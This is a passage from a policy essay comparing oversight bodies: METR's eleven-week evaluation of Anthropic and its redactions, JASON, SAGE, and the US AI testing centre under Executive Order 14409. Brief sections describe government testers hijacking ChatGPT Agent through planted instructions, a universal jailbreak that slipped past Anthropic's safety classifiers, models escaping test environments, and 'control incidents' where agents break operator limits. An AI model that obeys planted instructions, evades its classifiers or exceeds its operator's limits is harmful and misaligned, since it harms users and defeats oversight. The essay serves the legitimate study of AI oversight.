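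AI developers could copy much of this. An engineer who saw a model escape its test environment, or a colleague skip a safety check, could describe it to a neutral office that removes the names. The office would also weaken the link between a report and its consequences, which in theory is how a neutral mediator gets more information from a biased source. Anonymity would be harder to protect than in aviation. Many airlines fly the same aircraft, so NASA can hide a company's identity by leaving out its name, but a detailed account of a frontier model would often reveal which of a handful of developers built it. Immunity would also be harder to offer. The FAA can offer it because it can punish pilots, but a government with few penalties for AI engineers has little to waive, and its immunity would not stop an employer from firing someone it recognised in a report. The arrangement would suit reports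 of common, small failures better than reports of a single alarming discovery.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR collects evidence from companies directly. It began as a project of the Alignment Research Center and became a separate nonprofit in December 2023. In September 2026 its president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony about OpenAI's accidental hacking of Hugging Face. METR reported the testimony in its month-by-month *Updates*, along with about $71 million in funding commitments raised in the six months to August. It also works with the UK AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office. Companies give METR access and free use of their models.

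In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. On 15 October the company confirmed in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started doing so with METR. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess. It also named SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators.

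METR used its access to study whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The study ran for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. These figures come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), which also reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic and used free tokens (units of model use) from the company, mostly to analyse data.

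METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It relied partly on an index that combines many benchmark scores into one scale. Scores on Anthropic's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

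When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. That may mean Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes METR's confidence that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. He also notes that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, which may not represent messier work.

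Access to internal data let METR make a correction that an outside group without access could not have made. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that including Anthropic's unreleased models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. It also argues that, once those models are included, the data no longer fit an explanation that the public models alone could support, in which progress jumped once when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model and then continued at the old pace.

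### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and the evaluators wrote that the company had removed most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could "accelerate other AI developers". The removed material included the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which largely determine whether the acceleration will continue.

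METR had negotiated some protection. It could disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. It could also state its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is much better than silent editing because readers know where information is missing. They still have to trust METR's judgement about evidence that, by METR's own account, often had several plausible interpretations.

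The terms had improved quickly. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. The reviewers had agreed to this before the October announcement and expected different terms in future. Anthropic redacted nothing in the review. Secrecy also had little effect on METR's conclusions in the spring, when it assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, no company had redacted anything important to METR's conclusions. Companies seem to give up control fairly easily when an evaluator's evidence is not commercially valuable. The November assessment was harder because the best evidence about how fast Anthropic improves its models also shows how to improve them.

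### METR's criticism of the August risk report

METR also reviewed the risk report that Anthropic had published in August. The company had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less certain in the private version, which METR could read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

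The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters mainly because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at 2. According to Cotra's summary of the policy in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company crosses the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI plausibly explains the increase. Anthropic writes this policy itself, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated version of the threshold among the changes since the previous report. As with the one-gallon limit at Davis-Besse, attention went to whether the number was above or below the threshold.

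METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed its early-warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted assessment and was speaking for herself, thought that it had. Anthropic had said in a securities filing that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had done so, and attributed this to what it expected from future models. METR may have hastened the admission, although Anthropic was clearly moving towards it already.

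### Whether METR is independent enough

Before the assessment appeared, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not, because METR had too few staff, Anthropic could revoke whatever authority METR had, and METR was too close to the people it assessed. METR itself had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compared METR with accountants, who generally cannot audit people they have lived with or dated.

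Kwak would expect cultural capture where there are social ties like these, but METR's conduct is some evidence against it. In May 2026 METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. Three months later Anthropic gave METR more access than before, so METR has not lost its role by criticizing Anthropic so far.

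Gyges is stronger on authority. Anthropic volunteered the access, and although it has signed the White House accord that commits companies to use outside auditors or evaluators, it could probably replace METR with a more lenient one and still comply. Having several evaluators makes this easier, although it also lets officials compare their findings. The staffing, two and a half people for eleven weeks, was about half a person-year, which is very little for a company of Anthropic's size but was enough to correct the company's public account of its own progress.

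### Who pays, who holds the data and who can stop

The arrangements differ most in what a displeased party can do.

| | Health Effects Institute | Aviation Safety Reporting System | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | EPA and vehicle makers, about half each | FAA | METR's donors; Anthropic gives free model use |
| Who holds the data | The researchers; in the 2000 reanalysis, the original owners | NASA, which removes identities | Anthropic |
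| Who may publish | The institute, without sponsors' approval | NASA | METR, after Anthropic's redactions |
| Who can end it | Either sponsor, by withholding future money | The FAA or NASA | Anthropic, by withdrawing access |

METR avoids one obvious conflict of interest by taking no money from Anthropic, but Anthropic still removed most of METR's best evidence. Carmakers pay half of the Health Effects Institute's core budget but cannot remove a sentence from its reports. The comparison suggests that a company gains more influence from controlling publication and continued access than from providing funding, particularly when no law requires it to give outsiders access.

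A sponsor that left the Health Effects Institute would lose its say in the board, while its opponents would keep a respected research body. If Anthropic ejected METR, it would lose some reputation and perhaps investors' confidence, but no rival interest would take over the evaluators. Giving the work to federally funded research centres, as some have proposed, would make the assessor harder to dismiss, though the assessor would still need a right to see the data.

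Anthropic's reason for the redactions applies to sharing the evidence with other AI developers, but is a poor reason to withhold it from officials who can protect trade secrets. Mowshowitz has suggested that Congress subpoena the full report.

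## Science advisers and who chooses them: JASON and SAGE

If Congress obtained METR's full report, it would still need someone to tell it whether the redacted evidence supported the conclusions. Governments often put such questions to outside scientists, who mostly keep their university jobs. JASON, which advises US defence and intelligence agencies, nearly closed in 2002 after a dispute over its membership. SAGE, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, drew heavy criticism in spring 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, because the British government would not name its members.

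### Why the choice of advisers matters

Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, studied the panels that advise US regulators in *The Fifth Branch* (1990). Regulators often ask questions that research has not settled, such as how harmful a small dose of a chemical is, so advisers must judge what evidence is good enough. Jasanoff doubted that scientists could settle such questions alone, or that more public participation would fix bad science. She found that advice carried the most authority when scientists and the agency had room to negotiate which questions counted as scientific. She called the best outcome "serviceable truth", knowledge that is scientifically acceptable and sound enough to act on, though not certain.

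If advice involves this much judgement, two equally qualified panels could reach different answers, so whoever picks the panel has some influence over the result.

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. distinguishes advocates, who narrow the decision maker's options to the one they prefer, from honest brokers, who widen or clarify the options and leave the choice open. If a new AI model were unusually good at finding flaws in software, an advocate might urge officials to delay its release. An honest broker would also describe releasing it to security teams first, or releasing it with monitoring, and say what each course, including delay, would probably lead to. Pielke warned about "stealth" advocates, who present a political preference as though the science required it.

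### JASON's right to choose its members

JASON's members choose their own successors. They hold security clearances and spend several weeks each summer on problems that agencies bring to them. In 2002 all of them were tenured professors at major research universities, according to *JASON Back in Business with New Defense Contract* (Physics Today, 2002). A member could therefore tell the Pentagon that a favoured weapon would not work without losing their salary.

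This independence has produced some blunt advice. In 1967 four JASON members reported that using tactical nuclear weapons in Vietnam would achieve little against a dispersed enemy and would be a disaster if the other side did the same. A defence consultant later recalled that talk of using them stopped after the report. In 2009 JASON found no evidence that ageing and refurbishment had made it riskier to certify existing US nuclear warheads. Lewis (2009), in *JASON LEP Study*, thought this finding should end the campaign to replace those warheads with new designs.

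JASON chooses its own members, which protects it from its sponsors, but the sponsors may still get advice shaped by opinions that the members share. Steven Weinberg, who helped write the Vietnam report, later admitted that he and his colleagues had largely expected its conclusions from the beginning. He would not otherwise have worked on it, for ethical reasons that the report left out. The analysis may have been correct, but this is close to what Pielke means by stealth advocacy.

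The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds ambitious military research, had sponsored JASON for 42 years. Physics Today's *JASON Courts New Sponsor after DARPA Cancels Contract* reported that in late 2001 DARPA insisted the group accept two Silicon Valley executives and an engineer as members. JASON refused, and DARPA ended its sponsorship.

DARPA's spokeswoman said that JASON had failed to adapt since the Cold War, according to a news report reposted on the Information Security News mailing list. Steven Block, a member of JASON, blamed political influence. DARPA's argument was reasonable, since a group dominated by theoretical physicists probably knew less about the computer industry than people who ran parts of it. But if DARPA could impose three members, it could impose more, and the existing members would have known that when they wrote their next report.

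DARPA's decision threatened work that other agencies wanted. According to Nautilus' *Essentially Annihilated*, the Defense Department supplied $1.5 million of JASON's annual budget, while the Energy Department and other agencies supplied $2.25 million. Their money passed through DARPA's contract, so they could not pay for studies without it. Rush Holt, a physicist in Congress, protested to colleagues on the defence committees in a letter published by the American Institute of Physics (AIP, 2002). In May 2002 the Pentagon office that oversees DARPA signed a $3.3 million contract that ran to the end of the year, and JASON kept control of its membership.

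### Who pays for the questions

In March 2019 the Pentagon tried to drop JASON again. According to an official quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel*, the Pentagon cancelled the competition for JASON's next contract two days before the existing one expired. It offered to buy one study instead, without the arrangement that let other agencies commission their own. A spokeswoman told Gizmodo that the department's requirements had changed and that it now needed only one study. The MITRE Corporation, the non-profit that managed the contract, would have had to end all of JASON's work by 30 April.

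Members of Congress from both parties objected. *Congress Members Speak Up for JASONs* (Aftergood, 2019) quotes their warning that national-security agencies would lose "sober and sound advice". The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US warheads, kept the group going with an eight-month, $5 million contract for three studies (ExchangeMonitor, *NNSA Awards MITRE Corp. $5M Contract for JASON Studies*, 2019). Congress then directed the Pentagon to consult JASON "on an ongoing basis". But the Pentagon requested no money for the group in the 2021 budget, so the House added $3 million for its overheads (FAS, 2020).

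JASON had cost an average of $6.6 million a year since 2014, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon's Advisory Group, JASON, Survives Another Competition*, so saving money was probably not the main motive. FAS explains the group's trouble more simply, saying that few officials want independent evaluations.

In 2021 MITRE, the only bidder, won a new contract to manage JASON. Agencies buy each study with a separate order, according to the award notice in Defense Daily. The Pentagon later extended the contract from March to 27 August 2026, according to the procurement database HigherGov. In May 2026 the Pentagon asked university-affiliated and federally funded research centres whether they would take over managing JASON, which by then had about 70 members. HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete* gives 4 June as the deadline for replies, less than three months before the contract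 was due to end.

Under this arrangement, an agency that doesn't want to know something can choose not to order a study of it. JASON's control of its membership doesn't prevent this, because the members can only answer the questions they receive. An AI advisory group that sold its work one study at a time would have the same weakness. Congress could reduce it by giving the group a small budget for studies its members choose.

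### SAGE's hidden membership

SAGE has no fixed membership. The Government Chief Scientific Adviser convenes it in an emergency and chooses experts suited to it. Baroness Hallett, a former judge who chairs the UK's public inquiry into the pandemic, described how SAGE worked in her report on *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025). Patrick Vallance, then the chief scientific adviser, held the first meeting on Covid-19 on 22 January 2020. SAGE met 105 times over the next two years, with contributions from more than 350 scientists, many of them unpaid. Those whom Vallance admitted as participants debated the evidence. Officials who came as observers could ask questions or clarify a point, but otherwise listened and reported back to their departments.

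At first the government published neither the names of SAGE's participants nor its papers. It had usually released the papers after an emergency ended, which was tolerable when emergencies were short. In April 2020 *The Guardian* reported that Dominic Cummings, the chief political adviser to Prime Minister Boris Johnson, had attended SAGE meetings. The government replied that he had listened and occasionally asked questions. An adviser who hears scientists disagree may explain their uncertainty to a prime minister better than someone who reads a summary. But because the minutes were secret, outsiders could not check whether Cummings had influenced the discussion.

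In early May 2020 David King, who had once held Vallance's post, set up a rival called Independent SAGE. Some of its members also belonged to the official group. Independent SAGE published its advice, so people could see that qualified scientists disagreed about the government's policy. But it had no official route to ministers, and its name made the two groups easy to confuse.

The government published a list of SAGE's members that month and began releasing its papers on 29 May. By the end of April 2021 it had published 684 papers and minutes, according to its *Government response to Science and Technology Committee report*. Davis (2021) reported in *The Guardian* that some documents still appeared six weeks or more after SAGE had considered them, a long delay in an epidemic that can double within days.

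Participants also had to declare personal or business interests relevant to the meetings they attended. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which supports the chief scientific adviser, published these declarations in its *SAGE COVID-19 register of participants' interests*. A register lets readers discount an opinion from someone with a stake, though it does not remove the stake. Disclosure works better in a group than for a lone adviser because colleagues without the stake can object. An AI panel would need a similar rule, since strict recusal could deprive it of much of its expertise.

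Hallett identified the recruitment of participants as one of SAGE's weaknesses and recommended a register of experts, refreshed through open calls for applicants. The government replied in the Cabinet Office's *UK Government Response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 2 Report* (2026) that GO-Science already kept a register and would improve it during 2026. It treated open calls as a longer-term ambition because they might attract more applicants than officials could assess. Choosing from a register is faster than JASON's method and could bring in a wider range of people, but the government's own adviser still makes the final choice.

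### Questions that ministers did not ask

Hallett concluded that SAGE "did work well" and gave high-quality advice under intense pressure. GO-Science (2024) had argued much the same in its submission to the inquiry, calling the structure "fit for purpose". Yet the inquiry judged the response of the UK's four governments "too little, too late" (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, 2025). It also found that acting sooner could have prevented more than 20,000 deaths, as Dunton reports in *Covid Inquiry* (2025).

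Some scientists put most of the blame on ministers. *Lessons from the UK's handling of Covid-19* (2022) argues that government policy took too little account of the evidence at critical times. But according to the BBC, the advisers admitted underestimating how fast the virus was spreading. Vallance told the inquiry that they had also been wrong to think that restrictions short of a lockdown could control the epidemic precisely enough to produce a manageable wave.

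Ministers also made some decisions without consulting SAGE. In August 2020 the government subsidised restaurant meals through a scheme called Eat Out to Help Out, which the BBC reported the inquiry found had been devised "in the absence of any scientific advice". SAGE had no chance to comment on the scheme, so the quality of its work made no difference to the decision. The equivalent for JASON is a question on which no agency orders a study.

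When ministers did consult SAGE, they were often vague about what they needed. Vallance said their questions improved after May 2020, when the government replaced several overlapping committees with a simpler structure. A standing office to help ministers frame questions might have been useful earlier. It would also have power over the advice they received, because asking how to slow an epidemic leads to different advice from asking how to stop one.

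SAGE's job was to give a consensus view on scientific matters. Ministers received economic and social advice separately, and the public saw much less of it, but ministers repeatedly said they were "following the science". According to the summary in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), the inquiry concluded that this misled people into thinking decisions rested solely on SAGE's advice, and may have contributed to the threats and abuse some experts received. Jasanoff's book helps explain why the phrase appealed to ministers, since describing a political choice as scientific makes the scientists answerable for it.

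A single consensus also gives ministers only one answer, whereas Pielke would want them to see several options and the disagreements behind them. This may be the right compromise in an emergency. A minister with an hour to decide can't judge between epidemic models, but can ask how confident the scientists are.

### Advice that passes through one person

Ministers in Scotland and Wales depended on intermediaries for scientific advice. Nicola Sturgeon, Scotland's First Minister, complained that in the first weeks of the pandemic SAGE's advice was not specific enough to Scotland and Scottish ministers could not question its scientists directly. She had a Scottish group set up, but Gregor Smith, the chief medical officer who was supposed to link it to the government, attended only 8 of its 40 meetings in 2020. In Wales, the public health agency normally spoke to ministers through the chief medical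 officer. Mark Drakeford, then First Minister, said he could not rule out that hearing the agency's views more directly would have changed what his government did.

Hallett found that the problem was worst in Northern Ireland, where two officials largely controlled the scientific information that ministers received. One of them was away ill from February to late March 2020. Northern Ireland did not get its own advisory group until 27 April, after he had returned.

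Someone who advises a leader in person, as David Sacks has advised President Trump on AI, avoids these delays but brings only one person's judgement. A panel could also avoid the delays while drawing on several people's judgement if its chair had a right to brief the decision maker, a deputy who could step in, and a duty to report dissent.

### Secret advice and open advice

Scientists may speak more freely in private, especially about unlikely disasters or their own doubts. Some advice also contains secrets, and about half of JASON's work is classified. The British government added in its reply to Hallett that publishing advice in a novel emergency could lead to unintended or harmful outcomes. Hallett accepted exceptions for national security, personal safety, commercial confidentiality and legal advice, but wanted governments to publish everything else at the earliest opportunity. In its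 guidance on SAGE, the government promises only to publish advice "as and when appropriate", which leaves the timing to officials.

SAGE's experience seems to weaken the argument that publishing advice makes advisers less candid. SAGE kept meeting for more than 18 months after its papers began to appear, and Hallett judged its advice to be high quality throughout the pandemic. Minutes can also record an argument without naming the person who made it. But this is only one case, and nobody knows what participants would have said if the papers had stayed secret.

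Publishing advice helps advisers as well as the public, because outside experts can catch errors and ministers find it harder to misquote a document that anyone can read. An agency that stops publishing, as the US centre for testing AI models had by November 2026, loses both benefits.

Secrecy can also protect officials from embarrassment. FAS (2019) reported that the US Agriculture Department was refusing to release an unclassified JASON report on measuring crop production, saying it was part of the department's internal deliberations. *Lawsuit says Pentagon's future warfare panel lacks transparency and balance* (Terrill, 2026) reports that three watchdog groups sued in November 2026 over a Pentagon panel on future warfare, arguing that defence-industry executives should not be shaping military priorities. US law generally requires federal advisory committees to have a balanced membership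 and hold open meetings, partly so that outsiders can raise such objections before the advice takes effect.

An advisory group's answers need secrecy more often than its membership does. If a panel had assessed the cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026, naming the algorithms could have helped attackers. Publishing the members' names and interests would have revealed much less to them, though it might have exposed the members to abuse or foreign spying. The public summary of JASON's 2009 warhead study was another compromise, which gave critics enough detail to argue about policy.

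A government could set a release date for the advisers' answers in advance and require any official who wants to delay publication to explain in writing what harm it would do. Under that rule, the Agriculture Department would have had to explain who could be harmed by a report on crop production.

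## The US centre for testing AI models, 2023 to 2026

Since November 2023 the US government has had a small office within NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, that tests AI models. The office collects its own evidence, whereas panels such as JASON and SAGE mostly judge evidence that other people have collected. Testing lets officials check some of what a company tells them. By May 2026 the office had completed more than 40 evaluations and had agreements with five leading developers. Over the following months, however, the White House and the NSA made the main decisions about frontier models, often with little help from the office.

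### From safety institute to "super intelligence"

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute at President Biden's direction (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). When the department announced the institute's leadership team, Secretary Gina Raimondo said the job included engaging with civil society and business and working "in lockstep with our allies".

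The institute lost standing when President Trump returned to office. Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) reported that the new administration included the institute in its February 2025 mass firings of probationary employees, who are mostly recent hires. The institute's staff were not invited to that month's AI summit in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance said that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety".

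In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," though the institute had relied on voluntary agreements and had no power to impose limits. The centre's daily work seems to have continued much as before. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* cites two people familiar with the centre who said it was still testing frontier models and doing research as it had under Biden.

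Its priorities did change. In March 2026 NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI, including spreading AI through the US economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, and tracking competition with China. In autumn 2026 Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* reported. CAISI then took its current name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

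Lutnick also designated the centre as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing and related research. The designation came from a cabinet secretary rather than Congress, so it does not oblige companies or other departments to go through the centre. When Amazon had concerns about safety at Anthropic in June 2026, its contact was the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who does not oversee AI testing, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Companies with urgent concerns will probably contact whichever official they think can act.

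### What the agreements provide

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024, letting NIST "receive access to major new models" before and after their release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include other frontier developers. CAISI later renegotiated them to match Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described this as a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first.

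Developers often give CAISI versions of a model with the safeguards reduced or removed. If a model refuses to discuss nerve agents, testers can measure how well it refuses but not what information it could provide without safeguards. Officials need to measure that too, in case someone steals the model or finds a jailbreak.

The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and they regularly send comments through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that the centre convenes. The taskforce gives the centre, a small office in a standards agency, access to specialists it could not easily hire, such as weapons scientists.

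The centre can test a model again after release, which is useful because people find new ways to use and misuse a model once it is public. But companies can still refuse, because no law requires them to submit a model or fix the problems testers find. The public also has little information about the terms. Transformer reported that in May, the month of the announcement, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the three new agreements without explaining why.

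### Findings that went back to the developers

In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a web browser and other software for its user. The testers combined ordinary software flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions that the AI agent follows, to build an attack that worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day of the report.

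Anthropic gave CAISI and its British counterpart early versions of the classifiers that screen conversations with its Claude models for dangerous content. The government testers found a universal jailbreak, a method that works on many different harmful requests. It disguised the exchanges so that the classifiers missed them. Anthropic wrote that it redesigned its safeguards in response instead of only blocking that one attack.

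Both companies chose to publicise these cases, which reflect well on them. The cases still show that the arrangement can produce results quickly when testers find a flaw the developer also wants to fix. A finding that a model is too dangerous to release would be a much harder test, because the developer would lose money by acting on it.

In 2026 the centre's contribution became harder to see. Transformer noted in July that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found fewer, or it may have reported them privately and the companies did not mention them. Outsiders cannot tell which, and this is a drawback of relying on the companies to describe government testing.

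### Executive Order 14409, step by step

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that set up a separate process for the models most useful to hackers. Anthropic had found that its Claude Mythos model could discover thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software, and had delayed its release so that about 150 organisations could start repairing them. According to the order's text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the process works as follows:

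1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, develop a classified benchmark. This is a standard set of tests that measures a model's advanced cyber capabilities. They consult White House officials and the director of NIST.
2. The agencies determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The final determination belongs to the director of the NSA, who consults the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and other defence officials.
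3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies.
4. If the model does, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider threats, intellectual property, use and disclosure apply to this access.
5. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

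The order does not mention CAISI. The Commerce Department has a say in designing the process through the director of NIST, but it is not listed among those the NSA director consults about covered models. A month after CAISI presented itself as industry's main contact for testing, Trump gave the most consequential tests to an intelligence agency.

An earlier draft of the order would have given the government 90 days. Trump rejected it in May, hours before a planned signing ceremony, because he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* reports that David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI, called the change a "game changer" because developers could now take part without delaying new releases. A developer could also offer a review shorter than the limit and still follow the order.

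The order expressly rules out compulsory licences or approvals, but critics disputed how voluntary the process is. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, pointed out that the NSA assigns the label using a benchmark that developers cannot see or contest. "You can decline the program," he wrote. "You can't decline the label." That is clearly true of models the NSA can already use. To test an unreleased model, the agency would normally need the developer's cooperation, so a company could avoid the label for a while by not asking for the test.

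The Congressional Research Service, which advises US lawmakers, warned that the process could miss risks if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short. The agencies that examined the 737 MAX learned too late that Boeing had changed the plane's software. A developer that decides when to approach the government, and with which version of a model, could similarly leave officials with outdated information.

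### GOLD EAGLE

The order also created a clearinghouse for software flaws. Several companies with powerful models may find the same flaw, and the software's maintainers can receive more reports than they can handle. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm that they are real, decide which to fix first and distribute the patches.

The administration launched it as GOLD EAGLE on 14 July, 12 days after the order's deadline. The Treasury, Homeland Security and Defense departments run it with AI developers, open-source software providers and operators of critical infrastructure, according to the law firm Mintz's newsletter *AI* (2026). The government applies frontier models to vulnerability data and sends the most urgent information to defenders in government and industry.

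This is fairly pure liaison work. A developer has little to lose by reporting a flaw in someone else's software, whereas reporting a danger in its own model may mean delaying a product. GOLD EAGLE could therefore succeed even if officials learn little about the models that find the flaws. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget, and that collecting so much sensitive data in one place could attract attackers.

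### A framework that few people can read

The administration said on Monday 3 August that it had completed the voluntary framework on time, but it would not disclose the contents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. A White House official said the administration would not "broadcast" unclassified material to everyone.

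Officials went over the framework with companies the next day. Companies with access to it included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, according to the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*. Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train AI models. Its chief executive, who favours open-source AI, had met Trump and Lutnick in Washington the week before. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that uninvited companies and allied governments did not learn what the framework contained. It was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner.

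Some details leaked. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that the framework covers closed models, which only the developer can run or license, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national-security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told her that neither "state-of-the-art capabilities" nor "national-security risks" was clearly defined. Officials asked for models as close to launch-ready as possible, and people from several agencies would review them. Testing models this late makes it more likely that the government tests the version the public will get, but it leaves less time to fix a serious problem, and the version that a company's staff have been using for months may escape review.

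The review reportedly excludes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This could help smaller companies catch up with the leaders by sparing them a possible delay, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem "government-approved". Even companies that work with open weights did not know whether they could submit an open-weight model. The exclusion also covers Chinese open-weight models, which worry Washington most, though their developers were unlikely to join a voluntary review.

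Critics who usually disagree about regulation objected to the secrecy. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally opposes heavy regulation, called the process a "de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants enforceable rules for AI, argued that a rulebook cannot protect the public if only the companies know its contents. Representative Lori Trahan said oversight of AI should be in a civilian agency where people can see and question it. More than a month after the August meeting, the White House had not published the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

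Stigler's account of regulation would predict rules that suit the largest companies, and three of them did comment on the draft. Their comments do not prove capture, because officials needed to consult the developers whose models they planned to review, and some of the leading companies might have preferred no framework. But secrecy makes it impossible to confirm or rule out capture, because smaller companies cannot compare the rules with their own interests or show that a particular clause harms them. The administration could publish the obligations and confidentiality terms without revealing the classified threshold.

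### Why the centre stopped reporting on some models

In June 2026, the administration told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report described in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The instruction came amid concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A detailed report on a model's dangerous abilities could help someone choose which model to misuse. But the same concern gives hospitals, banks and other users a reason to want the results. By comparison, US car-safety officials set standards and publish crash-test results, which both buyers and manufacturers use.

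The Associated Press story on ABC News reported that members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. However, its description of a centre that has "stopped publishing its research" is too broad. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which CAISSI co-wrote, appeared in October. Later that month the data company Scale released DualChem, a set of tests for the risks of AI in chemistry, which FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described as the first from Scale's partnership with the centre. On 24 November, after the Associated Press story, NIST published *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which invites public comment on CAISSI's draft guidance until 22 February 2027. Uplift is the extra help that a model gives someone with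 a task such as making a weapon, beyond the help available without it.

The October guidance could be particularly useful to a liaison. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that break its operator's limits, and a near-miss as an event that could foreseeably have become one. It recommends that developers agree in advance on how to score severity and, after an incident, tell affected parties, the government and the public. Shared definitions could help turn incident reports into the kind of boundary object that Star and Griesemer described. All ten practices in the guidance are voluntary. Illinois went further in July with a law that requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

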